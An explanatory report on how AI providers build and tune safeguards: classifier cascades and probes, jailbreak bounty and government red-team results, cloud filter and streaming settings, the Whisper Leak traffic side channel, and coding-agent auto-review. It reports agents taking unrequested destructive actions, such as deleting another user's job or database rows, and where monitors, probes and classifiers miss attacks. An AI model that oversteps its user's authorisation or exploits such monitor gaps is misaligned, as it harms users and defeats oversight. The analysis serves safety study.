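The figures fit together fairly well. If the last-generation system still used 23.7 percent as much computing as the main model, 3.5 percent of that would be about 0.8 percent. This comparison is rough because Anthropic measured the 23.7 percent on an older and cheaper model. The share also depends on which model the system guards. The same classifiers probably add more than 1 percent to the computing for Sonnet 4.5, which is cheaper to run than Opus 4.0.

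The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. The production version refuses 0.05 percent of traffic, or one request in 2,000, which Anthropic describes as an 87 percent drop from the original 0.38 percent. But Anthropic's own re-creation of the older system refused only 0.073 percent, which makes the drop about a third. The exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade both refused slightly less than the production version. Adding the probe cut the cascade's remaining computation by seven-eighths but led to perhaps 14 more refusals per 100,000 requests. That increase is uncertain because Anthropic measured the designs at different times.

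Anthropic tested the protection by offering rewards of up to $35,000 to people who could get a guarded model to answer eight forbidden questions about weapons. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning a method that gets reasonably detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that worked on all eight.

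The vulnerability rates in the table are based on very few successes: 13 for the last generation, two for the exchange classifier, five for the two-stage cascade and one for the production version. One more success would have doubled the production version's rate, so the figures are too uncertain to rank the three newer designs. They do suggest that Anthropic made the savings without a large loss of protection. However, experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The production version could have similar weaknesses that the reward programme did not reveal.

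### OpenAI's fast classifiers and slow reasoner

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes a two-stage check for conversations about cybersecurity and biological or chemical weapons. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation is about either subject. If it is, a safety reasoner reads the conversation and blocks high-risk answers.

OpenAI's first stage checks for a topic, while Anthropic's checks for signs of harm. A topic is easier to recognise and may be harder for an attacker to hide. But a topic filter also escalates a student's biology homework, so *p* will be higher wherever many people ask innocent questions about the topic. OpenAI does not publish its escalation rate.

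With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added probes, which it calls activation classifiers, to the two most capable of the three models, Sol and Terra, for use on higher-risk subjects. When the activations suggest that the model may be about to write something harmful, the service pauses the output while a separate check runs on the content. The output resumes if the check finds nothing wrong. Other users see their answers without interruption.

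OpenAI tested the whole cascade on difficult examples chosen with the help of experts. The cascade flagged 94.8 percent of the high-risk cases in biology and 80.6 percent in cybersecurity. These examples are harder than ordinary traffic, so the miss rates may not apply to real use. The figures also do not show whether the fast classifier or the slower reasoning model missed the cases, so it is unclear how much a better reasoning model would help. It could catch only the cases that the classifier passed on to it.

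The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had more success against GPT-5.6 than Anthropic's testers had against its production classifiers. The institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours, and these jailbreaks did not seem to make the model less capable. OpenAI worked to block the ones reported, but the institute expected to find more. The two results are hard to compare because the institute was testing a different subject and could read the safety model's reasoning and exact policy, which real attackers cannot do. Even so, a cascade that works well for one subject may be much weaker for another, particularly cybersecurity, where the same request can come from an attacker or a defender.

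### What cheaper checks give up

Smaller classifiers are generally easier to fool. In 2025 tests, Anthropic trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data, and the larger ones consistently caught more attacks. But specialised training can make up for size. OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than its model gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons from a written policy. The stage that needs less computing is therefore not always less accurate, at least on the kind of content it was trained for.

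Unfamiliar content is a bigger problem for probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Training on long prompts would have cost over ten times as much, so the researchers changed how the probe combines its token scores. One new version uses the highest scores instead of an average, so harmless text around a dangerous passage cannot dilute the result.

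They also built a cascade that differs slightly from Anthropic's. It relies on the probe alone when the score is very low or very high, and sends only the uncertain cases to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. One version made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. Letting the probe block requests by itself saves computing, but a harmless request that gets a very high score is then refused without the larger model checking it.

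Google used this work to deploy probes in Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues report that their methods did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker keeps adjusting to the defence. Anthropic, by contrast, argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can control a model's words more easily than its internal activations. The low rate of successful attacks on Anthropic's system gives some support to this argument, but those attackers faced both a probe and a separate classifier. Google's result is a good reason not to rely on a probe alone.

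Probes can also react to words more than meaning. In one example from a post about *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, someone collected a food delivery through an emergency exit, and the probe labelled the situation high-stakes. Jokes about serious subjects lowered the score. Anthropic's probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. An average refusal rate of 0.05 percent can hide a much higher rate for a chemist, much as average benchmark results hid the slowdown on busy servers.

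### Stricter checks on the models of late 2026

The low refusal rate of January 2026 did not carry over to Anthropic's most capable models. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, it set the safeguards conservatively because the model could do serious damage in areas such as cybersecurity. They triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. This figure is not directly comparable with January's 0.05 percent of traffic, because one session can contain many requests and the newer safeguards cover more subjects, but the interruption was clearly larger. To soften it, Anthropic had an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer the flagged queries, so users got a weaker answer instead of a refusal after a false alarm.

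For the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic again chose a wide safety margin and accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless uses. It had reduced false alarms since Fable 5's launch, but the safeguards still triggered more often than those on Claude Opus 5. The savings in computing made it practical to check everything, but Anthropic still had to decide how cautious the checks should be, and it accepted more false alarms as the models became more dangerous if misused.

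OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, run with Astra's safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9 percent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7 percent of harmless requests, up from 1 percent. Part of the change probably comes from Astra's training, since the test counted the model's own refusals as well as blocked answers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had warned users that the extra checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long agent tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

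Astra kept the two-stage cascade and the probes from GPT-5.6, but OpenAI added a new monitor for tasks in which the model uses tools. The monitor examines the agent's reasoning and actions for signs of unrequested actions, such as deleting data, and can pause the task. It runs alongside the agent, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor pauses the task. OpenAI says the monitoring has a "significant compute cost" but gives no percentage. Astra's guardrails may therefore use more compute than GPT-5.6's, even though OpenAI kept the methods that reduce the compute needed to catch misuse.

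## Settings that let customers trade protection for speed

Many businesses rent AI models from a cloud company, which runs guardrails on their requests and decides which guardrails customers may change. Microsoft, for example, rents out OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, and one setting lets customers choose whether their users wait for the output filter or see text before the filter has checked it.

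### Azure's two streaming modes

By default, Azure collects a piece of the answer, runs its filters on it and sends it only if it passes. The user gets the text in chunks, after a delay. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes the alternative, an asynchronous filter, where Azure sends each token as soon as the model writes it and runs the filters in the background. If they find a violation, Azure stops the answer and sends the application an error, but the user may already have read the offending text.

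Microsoft guarantees that the error arrives within about 1,000 characters of the violation. At 20 ms per token, a model would take more than four seconds to write that much text, which is roughly 220 tokens. An answer shorter than 1,000 characters could reach the user in full before the error arrives.

The application itself then has to remove the text from the screen. Azure keeps reporting how many characters the filters have checked. In Microsoft's example, a user asks for the lyrics to "Hey Jude", and the filter detects protected text somewhere between characters 65 and 1,056. The application may therefore have to remove nearly 1,000 characters. A developer could hide text until the filters have checked it, but that would bring back the delay.

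The asynchronous filter changes only the timing of the output check. Azure still checks the prompt and rejects it if it breaks the policy. The same filters still check the whole answer, so Microsoft probably saves no computing power. Customers save no money on blocked answers, because in both modes they pay for the prompt and whatever the model generated before the filter stopped it.

Customers who choose the asynchronous filter may also lose some legal protection. Microsoft promises to defend customers against certain copyright claims over what the models write, but this might not cover text that the filter flags after the user has seen it. Some companies may care more about that coverage than about a second's delay. Microsoft recommends the default mode for uses such as customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. It suggests the asynchronous filter for internal programming tools and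 writing assistants, if the application can remove flagged text.

### From special permission to an open choice

Microsoft was more cautious about this setting at first. Zarfati (2023), in *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service*, presented it as available only to "approved, trusted customers". Customers had to apply for permission to use modified filters, and their use had to fit one of several categories, including chat, search, summarisation and writing assistance. These categories cover much of what people do with these models, so approval was probably the harder condition to meet. Zarfati wrote that Microsoft required approval because the filter might let through harmful passages that the default mode would have caught.

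Six months later, in May 2024, Microsoft opened the setting to every Azure OpenAI customer. Now anyone with permission to edit the filter policies in Microsoft's portal can change it. In *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service*, Microsoft mentioned the improved latency but gave no reason for dropping the approval requirement. The risk that Zarfati described remained, and Microsoft still warns customers about it.

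Microsoft tightened other parts of the system in the same period. In November 2023, its jailbreak detector was off by default. In July 2024, Microsoft added the detector and a filter for protected text to the default policy for new deployments. Existing deployments kept their old settings, much as older editions of Windows Server kept weaker defaults than newer ones. Customers who set up a service that summer therefore got more filters by default, but they could also more easily choose not to wait for them.

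Developers have been able to choose a filter configuration for each request since February 2025, according to an answer on Microsoft's support forum, *updates to content filtering*. A company could so use the asynchronous filter for its own programmers and the default filter for the public.

### Advice on fixing slow streaming

Some developers find the setting while trying to work out why their application seems slow. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for the web company Vercel's toolkit for building applications on models from many companies, addresses text from Azure that arrives slowly and "in big chunks". It calls this a Microsoft issue and says users have reported fixing it by creating a new content filter and changing its streaming mode from "Default" to "Asynchronous Filter". A 2024 version, Vercel's *Azure OpenAI Slow To Stream*, gave the same advice. A developer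 also recommends the change in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *In GPT4 streamed responses all chunks come in a single batch*.

The chunks are a by-product of the protection, but they look like a fault to someone who doesn't know about the filter. The current help page does not mention that users may see unchecked text if a developer follows its advice. The developer sees the improvement immediately and may never see the filter react too late.

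The page also describes a safer remedy, a function in the toolkit called smoothStream that displays text word by word after it arrives. This makes the chunks less noticeable without changing the filter, but it can't shorten the wait for the first words because Azure hasn't sent them yet.

These pages are evidence that developers look for ways around the delay, but they do not show how many developers have changed the setting, or how many of those built the software to remove text afterwards.

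### Which Azure filters need approval to turn off

Azure's main filters detect hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rate what they find as low, medium or high severity. By default, they block medium- and high-severity content. Since November 2023, any customer has been able to set them to block only high-severity content. For OpenAI's models, customers need Microsoft's approval to turn the filters off or to use "annotate only", which labels harmful content without blocking it.

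Requiring Microsoft's approval for "annotate only" is hard to reconcile with letting customers use the asynchronous filter without it. The asynchronous filter does protect better against long answers, because it stops them partway, and its error gives the application a clear reason to delete the text. But if a harmful answer is only a few hundred characters long, the user may see all of it under either setting.

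Even in the default mode, Azure completes a request without filtering if the filtering system is down or can't finish in time. It includes an error message in the response, and a developer who wants to withhold unfiltered answers has to write code that looks for this message. Many customers would probably want the service to keep running when a check is late or missing, but a hospital or a bank might prefer no answer to an unchecked one.

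### Google's filters are off by default

Google has gone further than Microsoft. According to Google's *Safety settings*, its adjustable Gemini filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, and a developer can turn them on in each request. The filters cover harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks.

In 2024, Google told people using AI Studio, its website for trying out models, that they could adjust the content filters but not turn them off. By November 2025, Google had set the default for its newer stable models to "Block none" in nearly all categories, while other models still blocked content with a medium or high probability of harm.

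Google attributes the current default to "the model's inherent safety" and does not mention speed, which means it relies on Gemini's training to do what the filters did. Newer Intel chips can similarly run without page-table isolation because they are immune to Meltdown, but users can still talk a trained model into breaking its rules. The filters that Google leaves off by default include the jailbreak filter, which is meant to prevent this.

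Some protections stay on whatever the customer chooses. *Understand and configure safety settings*, from Google's app development platform Firebase, lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the harms these protections cover. Nobody outside Google can change or disable these protections.

Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes two ways to stop the adjustable filters from blocking anything. "OFF", the default, also stops them from returning scores. "BLOCK_NONE" still returns scores, so that a developer can apply other rules, but Google restricts who may use it. Some customers can therefore turn the filters off but cannot get scores without blocking. This restriction may date from when the filters were on by default. One example on the same page still labels blocking at medium probability as the default, so a developer who read only that example might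 think the filters were on.

### Amazon's two modes and the hosting of open-weight models

On Amazon's Bedrock service, which rents out models from several companies, a customer who wants a configurable guardrail has to create it and name it in the request. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes the same choice that Azure offers. In the default synchronous mode, Bedrock holds each chunk of the response until the guardrail has scanned it. In asynchronous mode, it sends chunks immediately and blocks later ones if the scan finds a problem. AWS's *GuardrailStreamConfiguration* lists the mode as an optional field in the request, so whoever writes the request can change it.

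Amazon warns that the asynchronous mode cannot mask sensitive information. Masking replaces details such as phone numbers before the user sees them, so the guardrail has to hold the text back. A company that uses a guardrail mainly to hide personal data would lose that function by choosing the faster mode.

Amazon offers a setting between these extremes for Bedrock's agents. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives the default interval between checks as 50 characters, so an answer of 4,500 characters would need about 90 checks. An interval of 500 characters would reduce this to nine, and no text would have to go out unchecked, but the user would receive the text in larger pieces.

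The number of checks matters most for programming agents, which write long outputs and repeatedly send the same material. *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows*, a guide on the website of HKU SPACE, a Hong Kong college, warns that badly configured guardrails can slow these agents, raise costs and make the service reject requests because it receives too many.

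Microsoft also applies Azure's default filters to the open-weight models it hosts, such as DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download. The approval rule refers only to OpenAI's models, so customers can apparently turn the filters off for some of the others without asking. Microsoft would gain little from a stricter rule, since customers who disliked it could run the same model elsewhere without a filter.

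| Setting | Default | Who can change it | Charge | Speed given as a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure: holding text until checked | On | Customer's staff with permission to edit filters | Blocked answers billed in both modes | Yes |
| Azure: blocking by OpenAI models' filters | On | Any customer can loosen it; turning it off needs approval | Blocked requests billed | No |
| Azure: blocking by other models' filters | On | Customer, apparently without approval | None listed | No |
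| Gemini: adjustable filters | Off from Gemini 2.5 | Developer, in each request | None listed | No |
| Gemini: core protections | On | Google only | None listed | No |
| Bedrock: holding text until checked | On if the customer uses a guardrail | Developer, in each request | Extra checks can raise costs | Yes |

Microsoft and Amazon say they let customers show text early for speed, but neither gives speed as a reason for turning a filter off altogether. Delay seems to affect mainly the timing of checks, while considerations such as false refusals or confidence in the model affect whether customers run them at all.

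Developers who use OpenAI's own programming interface have to request moderation results if they want them with an answer, as OpenAI's *Chat Completions streaming events* explains. OpenAI can cut text from an answer with its own filters whether or not the developer requested those results.

### Whisper Leak

Streaming has a second weakness, which no content filter addresses. In November 2025, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or showed in *Whisper Leak* that someone watching a user's encrypted connection can often infer the topic of a conversation from the size and timing of network packets. This is a side channel, like those in processors. The watcher could be an internet provider, a government agency or a person on the same Wi-Fi network.

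Encryption hides the content of a message but not its length:

*encrypted size = original size + a constant*

If the constant is 100 bytes, a packet of 103 bytes contains 3 bytes of data and one of 110 bytes contains 10. A service that sends each token in its own packet therefore reveals the length of every token in order. The gaps between packets reveal how long the model took to produce each token. Answers on the same topic tend to produce similar patterns, which a classifier can learn to recognise.

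McDonald and Bar Or tested this on 28 models. They used a language model to write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each one 100 times. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, recorded the encrypted traffic and trained three types of classifier on it. They held back 20 of the 100 versions for testing, so the classifiers had to recognise wordings they had not seen.

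The researchers scored each attack on a scale where 100 percent means perfectly separating the two kinds of conversation. The best attack scored above 97 percent on 17 of the models. Scores were lower for Google's Gemini models, at 82 to 84 percent, and for Amazon's Nova models, at 71 to 78 percent.

A real attacker would have to find a few conversations among a great many, so the researchers estimated what would happen if only one conversation in 10,000 was about money laundering. For the same 17 models, an attacker willing to miss four-fifths of those conversations would not wrongly flag any others.

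That estimate is fragile because the test was much smaller than 10,000 conversations. The published figures fit a test with about 2,340 unrelated questions, a fifth of the total. One false alarm in 2,340 would be a rate of more than four in 10,000. An attacker who caught half of the target conversations would then be right only about 10 percent of the time, the figure the researchers give for four of the models. So "no false accusations" probably means that none occurred in a fairly small sample. However, the attack on one model kept improving with more data, and a government could collect far more than the researchers did.

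### Three countermeasures and what they cost

McDonald and Bar Or tested three ways to disguise the traffic. The table gives their results for GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model on which the countermeasures worked unusually badly.

| Countermeasure | Attack score before | Attack score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each packet | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly more data |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text arrives later, in bursts |
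| Sending fake packets among the real ones | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times as much data |

Sending five tokens at a time worked much better on most of the other models tested. At 20 ms per token, it would delay the first text by only 80 ms. Several companies already group tokens, probably to reduce network traffic rather than to protect privacy. Fake packets also worked better on other models. They cut the attack's score on Grok 3 mini from 90 to 72 percent when the attack used only packet sizes.

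Sending packets of equal size at a fixed rate would protect more strongly than adding fake packets, but it uses a lot of data and slows the text down. McDonald and Bar Or preferred fake packets because users still get each token without delay. As with the L1TF flaw on cloud servers, a partial protection that people would hardly notice was chosen over the most complete one.

Microsoft, judging its own fix, considers the attack no longer a practical risk on Azure now that it adds random text. A score of 92.9 percent, high as it may seem, does not settle whether that is right, because small differences in score can matter a great deal when the target is rare. Without any countermeasure, GPT-4o on Azure scored 90.1 percent, and an attacker looking for one conversation in 10,000 would have been right about 1 percent of the time. Claude 3 Haiku scored only one point higher, but an attacker who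 caught 5 percent of the target conversations would have been right an estimated 100 percent of the time.

Holding text for a content filter may also make the side channel harder to exploit, since it changes when packets leave. If so, an Azure customer who switched to the asynchronous filter would make exploiting it slightly easier. McDonald and Bar Or did not compare the two modes.

### Who fixed it and who can switch the fix off

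McDonald and Bar Or began telling the companies about the problem in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had fixes in place in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other companies declined to fix it, for various reasons, and several never answered despite repeated messages. The paper does not name these companies, so their customers cannot learn from it that they are exposed. In its public announcement, Microsoft praises an "industry-wide response" and names only the four companies that acted.

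The overhead can hardly explain the refusals, at least where random padding would work. The idea wasn't new either. In 2024, Weiss and colleagues showed that token lengths can be enough to reconstruct much of an answer, and the internet company Cloudflare started adding random text that March. OpenAI followed 17 months later, after McDonald and Bar Or had contacted it. A company may not add a protection, even one with almost no overhead, until someone demonstrates an attack on its own product.

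By default, OpenAI pads each piece of a streamed answer with random characters in a field called "obfuscation". It describes the overhead as small, which makes sense because every piece already carries labels such as the model's name. Developers can save some bandwidth by setting include_obfuscation to false, but OpenAI recommends turning the padding off only "if you trust the network links" between the application and its service. OpenAI's *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions* shows the same default and option in its newer Responses interface.

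Unlike the asynchronous filter, this switch doesn't meaningfully increase speed, so few developers have much reason to use it. Developers who use it save a little money, but their users lose privacy. The padding also covers only the connection between OpenAI and the developer's server. If that server sends the user text one token at a time, its packets can reveal the same pattern unless the developer pads them too.

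Users can protect themselves by choosing a service that does not stream, though they then see nothing until the whole answer is ready. Microsoft also suggests using a virtual private network, or avoiding sensitive subjects on untrusted networks.

### Other speed features that leak

Streaming is one of several features that make AI services feel faster but also leak information. McDonald and Bar Or summarise earlier work on two others. Carlini and Nasr (2024) studied speculative decoding, in which the service guesses several tokens ahead and then checks the guesses. Predictable text comes out faster, so someone timing the packets can learn about the content. Speculative decoding resembles speculative execution in processors, which can also leak information through timing.

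The other feature is the prompt cache. A service can store its processing of one prompt and reuse it when another request begins with the same text. If 900 tokens of a 1,000-token prompt are already in the cache, the model has to process only the remaining 100, and the answer starts noticeably sooner. Xinyao Zheng and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker sharing the same machine can exploit this by sending guesses at what other people have written and measuring the response times. A fast response suggests that somebody has already sent that text.

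A service can prevent this between customers by giving each one a separate cache. How much this slows the service depends on whether the repeated text comes from one customer or many. A company that puts the same instructions in front of every request, as Uber does with its guardrail, would lose almost no speed, because its own requests keep filling its cache. But if 1,000 customers each ask one question about the same public document, a service with separate caches has to process the document 1,000 times instead of once.

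Giving each customer a separate cache can also leave a customer's own users exposed to one another. All the users of one company's chatbot may share that company's cache, so one of them could still test guesses about what another has typed. Preventing this would take a separate cache for each user, and the company could then no longer process its standard instructions once for everybody.

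## Approval prompts and automatic checks in coding agents

A coding agent runs commands and edits files on a developer's machine, and the simplest guardrail is to make it ask first. These prompts take the developer's time and attention rather than computing power, and the developer can usually turn them off. Nobody has a good count of the servers running with processor mitigations off, but Anthropic can see how people use its coding agent, Claude Code, and in August 2026 it published figures on how they respond to the prompts.

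### What users did with the prompts

In its original default mode, now called Manual, Claude Code asks the user for approval before most actions that edit files, use the network or run shell commands, which are text instructions to the operating system. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported 93 percent in March.

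People may still be reading approval prompts even if they approve almost all of them. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9 percent of all commands. Anthropic points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude shows them, so they do read some of its requests. But this only suggests that they read commands too, because people can disagree with a plan for many reasons that don't apply to a command that runs the tests.

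Users' settings are better evidence. Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had used bypass mode, which skips nearly all prompts, or had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. That figure includes both people who clicked once for a harmless command and people who have worked without prompts for months. The share of interactive sessions that started in bypass mode, 25 percent, is a clearer measure. Some of those sessions may have run in isolated containers, where Anthropic considers the mode acceptable.

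By June, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had also written rules that let certain shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Only 5 percent allowed every shell command, but another 43 percent had rules for interpreters such as Python. These rules look much narrower than bypass mode but allow nearly as much, because an interpreter can run almost any program.

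Users who turned off approval prompts had more to gain than an administrator who turns off a processor mitigation to recover a few percent of performance, because one unanswered prompt can hold up a whole task.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's replacement for the prompts, auto mode, leaves most approvals to a classifier. It works as a cascade, but many actions never enter it:

1. Claude Code immediately allows most actions that change nothing, such as searching files, and most edits inside the project folder, which the developer can review later. It also allows commands that match the user's narrower rules, but suspends broad ones like those for Python.
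2. Nearly everything else, including other shell commands and web requests, goes to a fast check. A model answers with a single token, to block or allow, and has instructions to block when in doubt.
3. If the answer is to block, the model checks the same action again, this time reasoning before it decides.

The second check needs less computation because the service can reuse nearly all its processing from the first. The two inputs differ only in the final instruction.

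The classifier has to decide whether the user authorised an action, which is often harder than recognising that the action is risky. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user tells the agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tries to delete the job with the most similar name on a shared cluster. Auto mode should block this, because the job might belong to somebody else.

The classifier bases that decision on the user's messages and the agent's actions, without reading the agent's explanations or tool results. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to approve an action. In Anthropic's tests, including the extra text also made the classifier worse at spotting actions that went beyond the user's request. A separate probe scans the tool results for hidden instructions and adds a warning if it finds any.

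When a check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, so a false refusal usually leads to one extra attempt and does not interrupt the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

### Fewer false refusals, more misses

Anthropic published these results for the two stages in March 2026:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
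|---|---|---|
| False refusals among 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses among 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses among 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1.8% | 5.7% |

As in any such cascade, the second stage can remove false refusals but cannot catch what the first stage missed. Auto mode would have been hard to use without it. At a false-refusal rate of 8.5 percent, an agent would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 harmless calls, and the approval prompts would return. At 0.4 percent, it would reach the limit after about 5,000 harmless calls.

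In exchange, Anthropic accepted more misses. It calls its 17 percent miss rate "the honest number", but that rate comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found made the classifier worse overall.

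Anthropic considered auto mode a substantial improvement for people who were skipping the prompts altogether, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action.

Later work reduced some kinds of misses. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public, and the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. Auto mode also improved on attacks that Apollo had not shared, so the gain did not come only from tuning to the shared examples. But the attacks were deliberately malicious, so the result does not show how far the 17 percent miss rate for overeager actions has fallen.

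### The study of 1,053 testers

How good auto mode needs to be depends on how well people check approval prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them do coding work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Once per session, a prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed.

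The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The published counts also show how much the two overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If the tester and auto mode had both checked every command, together they would have caught 943, or 89.6 percent. Adding a person to the automatic check would therefore have brought almost no benefit in this study, even with the person answering every prompt.

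People also did worse in longer sessions. They stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early on, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but testers who clicked through quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. In that case, part of the drop reflects a change in who was being tested.

The 13.6 percent figure probably understates how carefully developers check commands on their own systems, because the testers had no code of their own at risk and lost nothing by making a mistake. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study cannot show whether people become more careful after a bad experience. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which may have made them easier for the classifier to catch than the borderline cases in ordinary work. In addition, Anthropic was studying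 its own product shortly before making it the default. Still, developers on real projects would have to be several times as careful as the testers to match the classifier, and that gap is too large to dismiss because of the setting.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. These sessions are closer to real life than the tester study, but users chose their own mode, and people who kept the prompts may have been doing riskier work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they do not give the rate of harm across all use.

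### From option to default

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview on its Team plan, and developers had to turn it on. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that the mode might have a small effect on cost and delay. Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026) reports that auto mode reached the cheaper Pro plan in May. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.156 to v2.1.158 Major Updates* (2026) says it reached the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds on May 30. Customers there had to set a special variable to use it until Anthropic dropped the requirement in a July update.

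On August 14, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic had stopped charging those customers for the classifier a week earlier. Until then, each check had used some of the tokens they paid for, so they could save a little money by turning the classifier off. Anthropic now pays for the checks, but customers still have to wait for each one and occasionally get a false refusal.

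Enterprise customers and those who use Claude through a programming interface or another company's cloud briefly kept Manual mode as their default so administrators could review the change. Aleinikov (2026) reported in *Claude Code Modes Compared* on September 28 that auto mode was the default from version 2.1.283. Anthropic's current documentation confirms that this applies to interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan and provider. Scripted runs still start in Manual mode, as do sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. Administrators can turn auto mode off altogether.

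Some customers are still charged for the classifier. In August, Anthropic said it planned to stop charging enterprise and cloud customers too, but according to the current documentation, separate classifier calls still count toward their usage. There is no separate call when Anthropic's or the cloud company's server checks the action as part of the session's normal requests. Claude Code now requests this server-side check by default on the clouds, but not every platform and region offers it.

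If the server accepts the job but returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action. Azure's default text filter lets the answer through when the filter is down or too slow. Claude Code's choice is safer, but a fault in the checking service can then hold up the work. Customers can also add to the default checks with a setting that sends nearly every shell command to the classifier, even those that match the user's narrow rules. Anthropic says this setting "trades latency for coverage".

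The new default does not automatically reach the developers auto mode would help most, those who start Claude Code in bypass mode, because their choice overrides it. On the individual and Team plans, Claude Code asks developers who saved bypass mode as a personal default once whether they want to switch, and they can decline. Those who request bypass mode at each launch stay in it. The default mainly changes sessions that would otherwise have shown prompts. The 25 percent figure predates the change, so it doesn't measure how many bypass users have since moved to auto mode.

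Anthropic reports that auto mode users at companies complete about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). That could persuade some employers of bypass users, but not necessarily the users themselves, who already work without interruptions. The figure may partly reflect which developers chose auto mode.

### How OpenAI's Codex reviews actions

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with approval prompts in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Users switched to Full Access mode, wrote rules that allowed any Python command, and approved actions they did not fully understand. In April 2026, OpenAI released Auto-review, which sends approval requests to a second agent.

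Codex relies more on a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and network connections a command can use. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says that actions allowed inside the sandbox run without review. The reviewer checks requests to go outside the sandbox, such as to edit a file elsewhere or reach a blocked website. Claude Code also has an optional sandbox, but its auto mode does not depend on it.

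Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review.
- The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720.
- It denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

With manual approval, a person would have had to answer all 720 requests. At ten seconds each, that would have taken two hours, not counting the time Codex would have spent waiting for the person to notice. With Auto-review, a person had to answer in only three cases.

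The reviewer approved about 99 percent of requests, an even higher rate than Claude Code's users, though the two groups were judging different requests. Frequent approval can be correct, so finding out whether a reviewer is careful requires testing it on dangerous actions. OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3 percent of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far. Anthropic's caught 83 percent of its 52 real cases, but the two sets of cases differ too much to rank the reviewers.

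The products also give their reviewers different information. OpenAI's reviewer receives tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning, and can occasionally look things up. It therefore has more context than Anthropic's classifier, including evidence about where a file or job came from, but it is also exposed to text that the user did not write. OpenAI interrupts the agent after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

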